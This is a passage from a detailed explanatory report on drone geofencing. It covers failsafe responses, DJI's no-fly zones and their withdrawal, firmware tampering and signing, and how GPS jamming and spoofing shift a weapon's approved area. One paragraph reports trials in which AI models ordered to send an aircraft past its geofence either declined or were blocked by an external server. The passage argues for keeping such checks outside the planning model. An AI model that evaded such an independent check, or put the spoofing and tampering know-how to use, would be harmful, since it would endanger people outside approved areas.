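Hovering is the mildest option, and it gives the pilot time to decide. But a multirotor needs a position fix to stay in one place. Without one, it can stay level and hold its height by barometer while the wind carries it over the boundary. A fixed-wing aircraft has to circle instead, and without a fix its circle also drifts downwind.

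To return to its launch point, a drone needs a position fix, enough battery or fuel, and a permitted route. The software has to check the whole route, not only its two ends. In the notched area, for example, the points (9,5) and (1,5) are both inside, but a drone flying straight from one to the other would spend 6.7 of the 8 kilometres outside.

Landing ends the flight in a controlled way if the drone can control where it comes down. The first of Geuther and colleagues' two falls shows the danger of landing without that control. They had planned to send the drone towards the boundary, but when the operator switched it to automatic flight, it surged upwards and began an emergency landing without holding its position. The wind, estimated at 8 knots, carried it towards the boundary while the safety pilot tried to regain control. Safeguard cut the power before the pilot succeeded. The drone was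 39 metres up, descending at about 2.5 metres per second and drifting at 4.5 metres per second. At those speeds it would have drifted about another 70 metres before touching down, but after the power cut it travelled about 18 metres.

That failure was unplanned, so it is better evidence for an independent cut-off than the second test, in which the drone flew to the boundary as programmed. It also shows that a gentler response is not necessarily better at keeping a drone inside its area.

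Cutting power is the most dependable way to stop a multirotor, but also the most dangerous for anyone underneath. In NASA's Safeguard system it comes last, after rerouting and an emergency landing. Cutting power works less well on fixed-wing aircraft, which can glide a long way without an engine. For some fixed-wing aircraft, Safeguard's designers proposed also moving the control surfaces to positions that bring the aircraft down quickly.

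In the configuration that Geuther and colleagues tested, Safeguard cut the power if either of its two GPS sources failed or if they diverged too far. This rule is sensible over an empty field or a closed racetrack, but over a city, a brief loss of signal would drop the drone onto whatever was below, and a jammer could bring down every drone that followed the rule. If both receivers picked up the same false signals, they might agree with each other, and Safeguard would not cut the power. An operator could instead continue on inertial navigation for a limited time, but σ would grow, and the margin would have to grow too.

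### Boundaries that change in flight

A fixed boundary can be checked before take-off, but a boundary that the drone creates or updates in flight adds computing time to the delay τ. Vagal and colleagues tested a method that uses map data to draw close-fitting boundaries around irregular sites, both in a simulator and on a low-cost drone in a built-up part of the United Kingdom. Each check for a violation took about 0.27 seconds on the drone's computer and 0.006 seconds in simulation. At 15 metres per second, a delay of 0.27 seconds adds about 4 metres to the margin.

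Vagal and colleagues' method took one to two seconds longer to draw boundaries than ordinary polygons, although each stage took less than three seconds in total. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 45 metres in three seconds, nearly the whole margin in the earlier example, which is a good reason to draw as many boundaries as possible before take-off. The team found that their boundaries fitted more tightly across 1,309 sites, but people judged the fit by eye, and the team wanted tests in other regions before giving a figure for the method's accuracy.

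Sensors can cause more delay than computation. Azeem, Tareen and Ullah (2026), in *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing*, measured a total delay of 1,033 milliseconds in a system that checks the boundary from the ground. The GPS receiver, which updated its position once a second, accounted for 1,000 milliseconds, and the boundary calculation took 3. A receiver with ten updates a second would remove most of the delay.

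They also proposed a way to slow a drone gradually. Within a kilometre of the boundary, its permitted speed and height fall in proportion to the distance remaining. In simulations with starting speeds from 5 to 50 metres per second, no drone overshot the boundary. A drone that obeyed the limits perfectly would never reach it, because the remaining distance would shrink by the same fraction every second. A real drone faces delays and gusts, and a fixed-wing aircraft would stall well before its speed reached zero. The team has not yet tested the rule in flight.

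*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes Guardrails, software that is more adaptable than a fixed margin and has been flown on a modified F-16 fighter. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an escape turn at that moment, and calculates the smallest clearance, h, between that path and any limit. The software then gives the escape turn a share λ = e^(−βh) of the control and leaves the pilot the rest, where β sets how sharply it intervenes. Far from the boundary, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally, but it rises to one when no clearance remains, and the escape turn takes over completely.

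The team tested Guardrails over five flights in September 2024. In one test, the pilot flew straight at a geofence, and the software turned the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the boundary. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the boundary, but Guardrails kept the aircraft parallel. In another test, which lasted ten minutes, the pilot tried several times to violate a geofence, a minimum height and an acceleration limit. The aircraft never crossed the geofence or went below the minimum height, but it slightly exceeded the acceleration limit. An earlier version stopped a quadrotor flying at more than 100 kilometres an hour before it reached a boundary. The aircraft model in Guardrails leaves out wind, so a strong wind towards the boundary would make its predictions too optimistic.

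These tests had a human at the controls, but a geofence can also block commands from software. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) reports 110 trials in which AI models received an order that would have sent an aircraft outside its geofence. The model declined and sent no command in 48 trials, and the server blocked the command in the other 62. If the trials were independent, 62 blocked commands without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of almost 5 per cent. The result nonetheless supports keeping the check outside the model that plans the flight, so that a bad plan does not also disable the limit.

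A check that runs separately from whoever is flying offers less protection if that person can turn it off. In one of the F-16 tests, the pilot ended the experiment by overriding Guardrails.

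## DJI's no-fly zones, how owners removed them, and why DJI withdrew them

DJI introduced no-fly zones in 2013. By 2017 it had an estimated 72 per cent of the small-drone market, which made its zones the largest trial of geofencing to date. For about a decade, DJI's drones checked their GPS position against a map of sensitive sites and would not enter the most strictly protected ones. Some owners removed these blocks from their own drones without DJI's consent. DJI did not need anyone's consent to remove the blocks itself, and from 2024 it replaced them with warnings, country by country.

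### From airport zones to GEO

On 26 January 2015, a government employee who had reportedly been drinking crashed a DJI Phantom in the grounds of the White House. Two days later, DJI promised a "mandatory" update that would stop its drones from flying within 15.5 miles (25 kilometres) of downtown Washington and add no-fly zones around more than 10,000 airports, according to *Drone maker disables flights over Washington D.C. after White House crash* (Kedmey, 2015). Most owners could decline the update and would miss out only on later features.

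The Washington zone also depended on a GPS signal. According to TV Technology's *Drone Maker DJI Adds D.C. No-Fly Zone*, a Phantom that lost GPS for long enough could fly into the zone and would then land itself. Landing would end the flight but leave the drone inside the zone. DJI soon withdrew the update. Siegel (2015), in *DJI rolls back buggy update that restricted D.C. flights*, reported the withdrawal in late February and wondered whether liability was part of the reason. A company that commits to keeping its drones out of an area may be liable for those that get in.

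In November 2015 DJI announced a more flexible system called GEO. *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) reported that it would use data from AirMap, a start-up that tracked airspace rules, including the temporary restrictions that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets over forest fires and stadium events. DJI opened a public test version in January 2016 (Schroth, 2016, *DJI releases public beta of GEO*). DroneLife (2016) covered the launch that July and the automatic updates for wildfires. These updates were harder to provide than airport zones, which can be stored in a drone's memory because airports stay in place for decades. A fire zone may exist for only a few days, and the drone's app must receive it in that time for it to be useful.

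By 2018 GEO had four types of zone, which Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues (2019) describe in *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope*:

| Zone | What happened | Who could lift the block |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The app showed a message | There was no block |
| Enhanced Warning | The app showed a message and restricted flight | The pilot, in the app |
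| Authorization | The app showed a message and restricted flight | The pilot, with a verified DJI account |
| Restricted | The drone would not fly | DJI only |

Pilots could verify an account with a phone number and a credit card. This discouraged careless flights and gave DJI a record of who had decided to fly, but it did not prove that the pilot had permission. To enter a Restricted Zone, a pilot had to send DJI an application and wait for staff to review it. *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, a government guide for emergency services, provides a model letter on an organisation's headed paper assuring DJI that FAA-certified pilots will conduct all flights.

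In the version of DJI's airport zones that Wallace and colleagues describe, drones could not fly at all inside a circle around the airport. Just outside the circle a drone could climb to 20 metres, and this ceiling then rose at an angle of 15 degrees for a mile. Airliners normally descend towards a runway at only 3 degrees, so the ceiling could rise above their path. If the circle ended one kilometre short of the touchdown point, for example, an aircraft would cross its edge at about 52 metres, well above the drone's limit of 20. But 150 metres beyond the circle the ceiling would already be as high as the aircraft's path, and 500 metres beyond it a drone could climb to about 154 metres while aircraft passed at about 79.

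The same circle also blocked drones to the sides of the runway, where nothing lands, with much less benefit. In 2018 DJI introduced "bow tie" zones, which protect the approaches to runways, and complex polygons around other sensitive sites, according to AOPA's *Study finds drones flying into danger*. AOPA, an association of American aircraft owners and pilots, welcomed the change.

### Whether the zones kept drones out

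The most direct evidence comes from Tampa, Florida, where Wallace and colleagues put an AeroScope on the roof of a commercial building for 19 days in February and March 2018. AeroScope is a DJI detector that picks up the radio link between a DJI drone and its controller. The team analysed 258 detections from 77 drones. None was in a Restricted Zone and two were in Authorization Zones, but half (129) were in Enhanced Warning Zones, or 227 counting ordinary Warning Zones. The team concluded that geofencing deters pilots only if it restricts the flight.

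That conclusion is plausible, but the counts support it less strongly than they seem to. The absence of flights in Restricted Zones means little without an estimate of how many there would have been if DJI had not blocked them. If 2 per cent of flights would otherwise have been in those zones, the chance of seeing none in 258 independent flights is 0.98²⁵⁸, or about half of one per cent, so the blocks probably made a difference. If the share was only 0.5 per cent, the chance is 27 per cent, and the result could easily be luck. The flights were also not independent, because the same 77 drones made all 258.

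Half of the flights were in Enhanced Warning Zones, but this does not show what share of pilots ignored the warning, because those who heeded it did not fly and so were not detected. The warnings had little effect if the zones covered about half of the places where people in Tampa wanted to fly, but they may have stopped many flights if the zones covered nearly all of them. Some pilots may also have had FAA permission, which the team did not check. Even so, at least 129 flights took place where the app had restricted flight and pilots could lift the restriction themselves.

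Wallace and colleagues also found a fault in the map. Three heliports in downtown Tampa, one of them at a hospital, had Warning Zones with a radius of only about 160 metres, and the zones were not always centred on the landing pads. Where they were not, a drone would have warned its pilot in the wrong place even if its software and GPS were working perfectly.

*Evaluating Small UAS Near Midair Collision Risk Using AeroScope and ADS-B* describes a similar study by the same researchers at the airport in Daytona Beach. They recorded 190 flights in 13 days and again found the zones "relatively ineffective" except where they restricted flight, as AVweb reported. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the report warns that many of its findings do not apply elsewhere, partly because nearby waterways and a race track probably attracted drone pilots. Both studies took place in Florida and detected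 only DJI drones.

Incident counts are even harder to interpret. Aircraft crews reported an average of 147 drone sightings a month to the FAA in 2016 and 188 a month in the first nine months of 2017, an increase of 28 per cent in the period after GEO's launch. But people were also buying and flying many more drones. If DJI made 72 per cent of drones and GEO stopped nine in ten of the incursions they would otherwise have made, total incursions would fall by 65 per cent. If the number of flights then tripled, there would be about 6 per cent more incursions than before GEO, even though GEO was working very well. Sightings might also fall for reasons unrelated to GEO, such as bad weather or crews growing tired of filing reports.

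The locations of sightings are also misleading. Wallace and colleagues cite a count by Gettinger and Michel in which more than 90 per cent of 921 sightings between 2013 and 2015 were in places where drones were forbidden. Most reports come from pilots flying near airports, where drones are usually forbidden, and these pilots rarely see drones flown over back gardens. Aircraft crews can seldom tell which company made a drone, and no sighting report records a take-off that a geofence prevented.

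DJI could have supplied better evidence, because it knew when it changed the rules in each country. Researchers could use those dates to compare flights around the same airports before and after each change, with countries where the rules had not yet changed as a control. When DJI defended its decision in January 2025, it cited "no evidence of increased risk" in Europe but gave no figures.

### Why owners could remove the blocks

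The no-fly zone check ran on the owner's drone and controller, and often on their phone. DJI controlled only the servers that supplied the software, the maps and the licences to unlock zones. It therefore relied on owners to install updates, go online often enough to receive new restrictions, and leave the software unmodified.

An owner who declined the 2015 update did not get the Washington no-fly zone. Owners who meant to follow the rules also had a reason to stay offline. In 2017 the US Army ordered its members to stop using DJI drones because of "cyber vulnerabilities". Fortune (2017) reported that DJI then promised a feature that would let users keep their phones or tablets offline during a flight. The feature addressed reasonable concerns about where the drone's data went, but an offline app cannot fetch a fire restriction that the FAA issued an hour earlier.

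From about 2017, modified versions of the firmware, the software stored in the drone itself, also circulated among owners. Some of them removed the no-fly zones and the height limits. DJI released updates that fixed the flaws these versions relied on and made it harder to return to older software, but owners who had removed the zones had little reason to install the updates.

Both sides in Ukraine have flown DJI drones with altered software, probably less to remove the no-fly zones than to stop the drones from broadcasting their own position and the controller's. An AeroScope shows both positions, and on a battlefield the enemy can use the controller's to aim artillery. A unit that can alter the software to stop the broadcast can also remove a geofence with little difficulty. Civilian owners who removed a zone risked a fine and their warranty, but a drone crew near the front could be in more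 danger if it kept the manufacturer's software.

Other drones never had a compulsory fence. In an open-source autopilot such as ArduCopter, the user decides whether to switch the fence on, draws its boundary and chooses what the drone does when it reaches it. Most people who use the fence want the protection, for example to stop a test flight from drifting over a road, but anyone who can program can delete the code. A rule that relies on manufacturers to install fences also does not affect people who build drones from parts, as workshops in Ukraine do in very large numbers.

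An attacker can also get past a geofence without altering the drone. In *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues note that most small drones use GPS as their only source of position for geofencing, so false satellite signals can defeat the check.

### What signed firmware adds

A digital signature lets a drone reject software that its maker has not approved. The maker runs the software, m, through a hash function H, which produces a short string of digits. Changing a single bit of m produces a completely different string. The maker then uses a secret private key to compute a signature s from H(m). The drone stores a matching public key, which can confirm that s goes with H(m) but cannot create signatures. If someone alters the software, its hash no longer matches the signature, and the drone does not install it.

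With secure start-up, also called verified boot, the drone repeats the signature check every time it powers on, so that it can catch changes made after installation. A small program in permanent memory checks the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and so on up to the autopilot. Older versions of the software would still pass, because their signatures are genuine, but they contain flaws that later updates fixed. To keep them out, a designer can number each version and have the drone reject any number lower than the highest it has run.

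Verified boot and signed updates are standard in phones but less established in drones. *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (2026), a study of three inexpensive models, lists them among recent proposals for making drones more secure and cites work that treats firmware authenticity as an open problem for civilian drones. Sharifi and colleagues add that manufacturers follow no common standard for securing their systems.

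Signed firmware would stop most casual tampering, because an owner could no longer install a modified version that somebody else had made, but it is less effective against a skilled owner. The signature identifies who approved the software, which can still contain flaws, and one serious flaw may allow changes after the checks have finished. The owner can also replace the flight computer. In June 2026 DJI announced that the US security company OnDefend had tested two of its models for five months and found no risks that it rated medium or higher. That result is reassuring for a buyer who worries about intruders, but it does not establish how well the drones would withstand tampering by their owners, who have unlimited physical access to them.

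The firmware's signature does not cover all the data the geofence check uses. Signed software will run as intended even if it is given a false position or a map that places a heliport 200 metres from its real location. A separate signature on the map would show that nobody had changed it since the signer approved it, but the signer could still have approved an inaccurate map. Whoever holds the private key can also sign a version with no geofence, which is in effect what DJI did next.

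### The withdrawal

DJI began withdrawing its no-fly zones in January 2024, in the United Kingdom and several EU countries whose official drone maps met technical standards, including Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the remaining EU countries were due to follow in January 2025. In the United States, DJI replaced its own maps with FAA data on 13 January 2025 and turned its Restricted Zones into Enhanced Warning Zones, where the app alerts the pilot but doesn't stop the drone (DJI, 2025). The Enhanced Warning Zones in the Tampa study were stricter, because the pilot first had to lift a restriction.

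On 17 November 2025 DJI began extending the change to "all remaining international markets" (DJI, 2025). Agricultural drones were to follow from December, and the service for unlocking zones was to close in early 2026. DJI did not mention mainland China, its home market, in the announcement.

DJI gave several reasons, including that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight and had not made geofencing compulsory in more than ten years. The FAA confirmed that it does not require manufacturers to include geofencing, according to SAN's *Chinese drone company won’t stop users from flying over sensitive US sites*. In 2015, US senator Chuck Schumer proposed a law to require it in every drone sold in America, but the bill stalled. One lawyer told Leswing at the time that the industry's voluntary geofences might help it to "hold off on draconian legislation". Because no law replaced the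 voluntary system, DJI was free to end it.

DJI's most persuasive reason for withdrawing the zones was that they often blocked people who had permission to fly. An American pilot could get instant approval from LAANC, the FAA's automated system for flights near airports, and then have to wait for DJI to review the same flight. According to DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025), the wait could last hours or days, even for emergency services. Such a delay could keep a fire crew from using a drone to look for a missing person. DJI had also based its airport zones on an international standard that did not always match the FAA's map. Ending the zones would also save DJI some staffing costs, according to a summary of an interview with the company in The Verge's *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying*.

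DJI's argument that GEO had always been a tool for education, never for enforcement, is harder to accept, because the system could stop a drone from taking off until DJI approved the flight. Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* reproduced an earlier DJI briefing slide and reported that the company used to promote the system as protection for sensitive sites.

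Critics included Brendan Schulman, a former DJI head of policy who had led the development of GEO. In comments quoted in Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025), he wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He expected the greatest effect among pilots who know little about airspace rules. He is probably right, because determined owners could already get past the zones, which most reliably stopped people who had not realised they were beside an airport. Some of those people will still be helped by reading a warning.

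Some people suspected that DJI had dropped the zones in retaliation for a possible ban on its sales in the United States. DJI denied this and said it had planned the change months earlier. According to Heise's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*, it was unclear whether the dispute had played a part. The first European countries had made the same change a year before, which favours DJI's account.

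### The collision over Los Angeles

Several news reports linked the American change to a collision a few days earlier. On 9 January 2025 a DJI drone struck a Super Scooper, a firefighting aircraft from Quebec, over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. The drone's pilot had launched it from the top of a car park to look at the damage, flown it at least 2,500 metres and lost sight of it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025). The collision left a hole about 3 by 6 inches in the aircraft's left wing. The aircraft landed safely, but officials stopped all other aerial firefighting until they had confirmed that no other drones were in the area, NBC 7 San Diego reported.

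The collision happened four days before the withdrawal of the American zones took effect, so the withdrawal cannot have caused it, and the accident is better evidence about the old system. The FAA had already banned drones near the fires, and DJI had designed GEO to apply such restrictions. According to a news report quoted on the Pilots of America forum, the pilot's lawyers said that he had relied on the drone's geofence and that it had failed. Defence lawyers have a reason to blame the equipment, and the public accounts do not establish what went wrong. The restriction may have been missing from DJI's map, or the pilot's app may not have received it. A pilot who trusts a geofence may check the official map less carefully, so a geofence with a missing zone can be more dangerous than no geofence.

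The case also tests DJI's proposed substitute for the zones, Remote ID, a system in which drones broadcast their identity and position. DJI argued that it makes the rules far easier to enforce. Commercial UAV News' *Understanding and Contextualizing the DJI Drones GEO System Updates* disagreed, citing the technical limits of some Remote ID equipment and probable low compliance among owners of older drones. The drone in Los Angeles weighed less than 250 grams, and pilots can switch off Remote ID on models that light. Engadget reported that it may not have been broadcasting, so the FBI had to look for the pilot by other means. Even perfect identification would not have prevented the collision, because it would have come after the drone hit the wing. The FBI did find the pilot, who received 14 days in prison, 30 days of home detention and a fine of $156,000, according to DroneDJ.

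Like the blocks it was supposed to replace, Remote ID runs on equipment that the owner controls. In October 2026 DJI warned of a pirated copy of its flight app that lets drones take off in restricted zones and turns off remote identification (Seyfferth, 2026, *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt*). The warning suggests that some take-off blocks had survived the withdrawal and that owners still wanted to avoid them.

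### When an army owns both the weapon and the fence

DJI was at least separate from the drone owners its no-fly zones restricted, and neither could easily give orders to the other. In an army, headquarters would set the zones and the crew would fly the drones, but both belong to the same organisation and want to win the same battle.

Headquarters has some advantages that DJI lacked. It can keep munitions locked up, inspect them before they reach the crew and punish a soldier who tampers with one. A loitering munition usually flies only once, so a crew has little time to modify it, although a modification that one unit discovers could spread to every munition of the same type. Signed firmware would also help, as long as headquarters keeps the private key away from the front. These precautions protect against tampering by a crew, but not against a decision by headquarters to change the software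 itself.

An outside company could control the geofence instead, but armies have good reasons to refuse. In 2017 DJI's no-fly zones covered large parts of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State fighters were using small drones to drop explosives. In March 2022 a Ukrainian minister asked DJI to stop Russian forces from using its drones. DJI offered to geofence all of Ukraine if the government formally requested it, but this would also have restricted Ukraine's own DJI drones. No army would want a foreign manufacturer able to disarm its munitions during a war, and few would trust even a domestic one with that power.

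The delays that annoyed DJI's customers would be much less tolerable in combat. Targets can move within minutes, so a commander cannot wait hours for approval of a larger area. An army would need a fast way to change the boundary, but the Tampa study shows the danger of making it too easy. If a crew can lift the restriction with a few taps, it may do so routinely. Requiring a second person at headquarters to approve each change would take longer but would make approval a more meaningful check.

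Commanders could also adapt DJI's argument about responsibility and say that, because the law of war already holds them responsible for attacks, a weapon should warn its operator about a boundary and leave the decision to a human. This suits camera drones, which seldom hurt anyone when they stray, better than it suits weapons. A warning that the operator dismisses does not protect people outside the approved area, and punishment comes too late to help them.

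DJI announced publicly that it was withdrawing its no-fly zones, so airports and prisons at least knew they needed other protection. An army that removed a geofence from its munitions would have good reason to keep the change secret, and people living just outside the approved area might learn of it only after a strike.

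## How jamming and spoofing defeat a location check

An enemy can defeat a weapon's geofence by interfering with the satellite signals the weapon uses to compute its position, without touching the weapon or altering its software or map. Jamming leaves the location check without a position, and spoofing gives it a false one. For a weapon, spoofing is more dangerous because it can make the check pass in a place that no human approved.

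### How a receiver computes its position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. The satellites carry atomic clocks, but the receiver has a cheap quartz one, and if that clock is a millionth of a second fast, every distance comes out 300 metres too long. The receiver therefore needs distances to at least four satellites to solve for its three coordinates and its clock error. According to Penn State's *The Navigation Solution*, a quartz clock is good enough because the receiver can solve for this error.

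Sanz Subirana, Juan Zornoza and Hernández-Pajares (2011), in *Code Based Positioning (SPS)*, set out the equation for each satellite i. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

ρᵢ = √((xᵢ − x)² + (yᵢ − y)² + (zᵢ − z)²) + cb

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance to satellite i, corrected for known errors such as delays in the atmosphere. Satellite i is at (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ), the receiver is at (x, y, z), and b is the receiver's clock error. The receiver usually starts from a rough guess and improves it in steps. A few steps are typically enough, even if the first guess is the centre of the Earth. With more than four satellites, the receiver computes the position that best fits all the distances.

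The same calculation is easier to follow in one dimension. Suppose transmitters stand at the two ends of a straight road 100 kilometres long, and a receiver is x kilometres from the western end. It measures ρ₁ = x + cb and ρ₂ = 100 − x + cb. Subtracting them gives x = (ρ₁ − ρ₂ + 100)/2, and adding them gives cb = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ − 100)/2. If the measured distances are 43 and 63 kilometres, the receiver is 40 kilometres along the road, and its clock error adds 3 kilometres to each distance. If counterfeit signals change the measured distances to 28 and 78 kilometres, the receiver computes that it is 25 kilometres along, with the same clock error, and this false position fits the new measurements as exactly as the true position fit the original ones.

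Extra satellites help a receiver detect a fault in one of them, because a single wrong distance will not fit with the rest. They are much less useful when all the signals are counterfeit and match the same false position. The distances then agree with one another, so the receiver may report a small estimated error even though its position is wrong by kilometres.

### Why the signals are easy to drown and to copy

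GPS satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, and radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a signal sent at the same power from one kilometre away would arrive 400 million times stronger. Interference can also be accidental. Andrew Dempster, a satellite navigation researcher quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, warned in 2011 that badly controlled signals from television towers or laptops could overpower GPS.

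Governments publish the format of civilian signals so that any company can build a receiver, but a spoofer can use the same information to imitate them. The US Government Accountability Office, in a passage reproduced by the UT Radionavigation Laboratory, attributed this vulnerability to the signals' "transparency and predictability". Military signals are encrypted and much harder to copy. Europe's Galileo has offered cryptographic authentication on an open signal since 2025, so Sharifi and colleagues' statement that only military systems have it is out of date. Only receivers that support the Galileo service benefit from it.

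### No position or a false one

When jamming removes the position fix, the geofence falls back on the response its designer chose, such as landing or continuing on inertial navigation. Sharifi and colleagues estimate that inertial navigation on small drones remains useful for seconds to minutes, depending on sensor quality. They also warn that hovering, a common default, leaves a drone exposed to further attack in contested airspace.

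Spoofing does not trigger the lost-fix response, because the receiver still has a fix. Crude attempts often make the position jump, which software can detect. More careful attempts shift the reported position away from the true one slowly enough to pass for ordinary error. The polygon test then works as designed, but it uses the false coordinates.

### How a false position moves the approved area

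Let t be the weapon's true position and d the offset that spoofing adds, so that the reported position is t + d. The check passes when the reported position is inside the approved area A. This can be written as:

t + d ∈ A, which is the same as t ∈ A − d

A − d has the same shape and size as the approved area but is shifted by the opposite of the offset.

Consider an approved box that runs from 0 to 10 kilometres east of a reference point. If the weapon reports itself 15 kilometres west of where it really is, d is −15, and the check passes between 15 and 25 kilometres east. Smaller offsets leave some overlap:

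| Weapon reports itself | Check passes between | Approved width still permitted |
|---|---|---|
| At its true position | 0 and 10 km east | 10 km |
| 1 km too far west | 1 and 11 km east | 9 km |
| 6 km too far west | 6 and 16 km east | 4 km |
| 15 km too far west | 15 and 25 km east | None |

Spoofing that shifts the permitted area without changing its size wrongly permits as much area as it wrongly blocks. If the area is a ten-kilometre square, an offset of one kilometre to the west wrongly blocks 10 square kilometres along one side and wrongly permits 10 square kilometres along the other. A defender who spoofs signals to block an attack probably does not know where the attacker drew the box, and so cannot tell who lives in the wrongly permitted strip.

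Keep-out areas move by the same amount. Suppose the box contains a hospital, and the commander has drawn a keep-out area around it from 4 to 5 kilometres east. With the one-kilometre offset, the weapon applies that area from 5 to 6 kilometres east, so the check now passes at the hospital. An offset of 15 kilometres would be safer for this hospital, because the whole box would move away from it, but not for anyone 20 kilometres east.

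A safety margin works only if it is at least as large as the offset. A 50-metre margin, chosen for ordinary receiver error, would only shrink the shifted box by 50 metres on each side.

Spoofing can also falsify the receiver's clock, according to UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012). If a commander approves attacks from 14:00 to 16:00 and the munition's clock is three hours slow, the munition will pass the time check from 17:00 to 19:00. Designers can prevent this by having the crew set the munition's own clock before launch and making the munition ignore satellite time during flight.

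### Why the weapon may fly to the wrong area

Most drones steer by the same position that they check against the boundary, so the offset that shifts the area also takes the weapon into it. The autopilot steers to make the reported position match the planned one, so the aircraft ends up at the planned position minus d. If the plan is to circle at the centre of the box, five kilometres east, the 15-kilometre offset makes the weapon circle 20 kilometres east, at the centre of the shifted box. The steering and checking errors cancel out, so the check passes throughout.

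*Drones in Distress* (Eldosouky, Ferdowsi and Saad, 2019) models the same effect. A drone given a false position plots a course to its destination from the wrong starting point, so its true path runs parallel to the one it computes. In the model, a spoofer who wants to stay undetected can impose only a limited error at each step.

The counterfeit signals also have to keep reaching the aircraft. If it flies out of their range and recovers the genuine signals, it reports its true position again and the check should fail. That protects people outside the box only if the weapon has not already attacked and passing an earlier check does not leave the warhead armed.

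### The drone that Iran captured

In December 2011 Iranian state television showed an RQ-170, a stealthy American surveillance drone that had been flying for the CIA. An unnamed Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had cut the drone's link to its operators, which left it on autopilot, and had then given it false GPS positions. The engineer said the drone landed in Iran because its navigation system computed that it was at its base in Afghanistan. The two sites were at slightly different altitudes, and the engineer blamed this for the damage to the drone's underside.

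American officials disputed this. Government Executive's *Officials* (2011) reported that the probable cause was a problem with the navigation system, and a Pentagon spokesman quoted by ABC News saw no sign of "hostile activity of any kind". General Norton Schwartz, the head of the US Air Force, later said that the service knew the cause but would not discuss it, according to Iran Times' *US Air Force says it knows what brought drone down*. Ragan's SecurityWeek report on the same interview goes further, saying that Schwartz ruled out any Iranian involvement. Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, doubted the engineer's story and cited an American official who called it "ludicrous".

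Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, called the Iranian claims "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. They also mentioned a conjecture that it might have switched to civilian signals when the military ones were jammed. If so, the mistake would have been to assume that any satellite position is better than none.

Both governments had reasons to distort the story, since Iran wanted to look capable and the United States did not want to admit that its drones were vulnerable. The engineer's account fits the mathematics of a shifted position, but someone who understood GPS could have invented an account that fit equally well. US officials said the drone had malfunctioned, but they initially struggled to explain how it came down in such good condition. The case shows that people took the threat of spoofing seriously in 2011, but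 it is poor evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack.

### The Texas tests of 2012 and 2013

Six months later, Shepard and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin produced much better evidence. At the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security, they tested spoofing on their own drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 19 June 2012. The drone was an unmodified commercial model, a helicopter about five feet (1.5 metres) long, similar to those that police forces used. It hovered at about 60 feet (18 metres) while the team transmitted false signals from a hilltop some 620 metres away.

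The signals indicated that the drone was rising, so its autopilot descended, and a safety pilot had to keep it under control. This is the vertical equivalent of the shifted-area result.

The drone's reliance on an altimeter did not prevent this. Its software did not use the height that GPS reported, but it still used the vertical speed from GPS to estimate height, and the false speed was enough. Eldosouky and colleagues' model assumes that spoofing cannot affect altitude, which does not hold for a drone designed like this one. A second sensor gives less protection if the software combines its readings with false ones.

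UT Austin called the test the first known unequivocal demonstration that spoofing could take control of a drone. However, Shepard and colleagues controlled the drone only for short periods, and found that steering one precisely is far harder than making it crash. The spoofer has to know the drone's actual position to within metres and predict how its autopilot will react. This difficulty offers some reassurance against an enemy who wants to guide a munition onto a particular building, but less against one who only wants to divert it.

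A month later, Humphreys told Congress that building such a spoofer was beyond an ordinary hacker but getting easier, and that there was no quick, cheap fix (*Taking It to the House*, 2012). He recommended requiring spoof-resistant navigation on non-recreational civil drones heavier than 18 pounds (8 kilograms). The drone in the test weighed about 10 pounds, so the rule would not have covered it.

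*Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (UT Austin News, 2013) describes how Humphreys' team tried the same thing on a ship in June 2013. The team was invited aboard the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht sailing from Monaco to Rhodes, and transmitted false signals towards its GPS antennas from the upper deck. No alarm sounded. When the navigation system showed the yacht drifting off its route, the crew corrected the course, and each correction took it further off the route. People on board could feel the ship turn, but the electronic chart showed a straight line. After several corrections, the yacht was on a track parallel to its intended one and hundreds of metres away.

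The yacht's crew watched the chart, much as an operator supervises a munition on a screen. If the operator's map shows only the position that the munition reports, the munition will appear inside the approved area whenever the onboard check passes. Supervision adds protection when the operator has another source of information, such as a camera view of a recognisable landmark.

Even an offset of this size would matter. An error of 500 metres at right angles to one side of a ten-kilometre square would wrongly place a strip of 5 square kilometres inside the permitted area, enough to contain a village. The test is strong evidence that a crew can miss a gradual error. But the team was on the yacht with its owner's consent and close to its antennas, so the test is only weak evidence about how easily an enemy could create such an error from a distance.

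### Spoofing over whole regions

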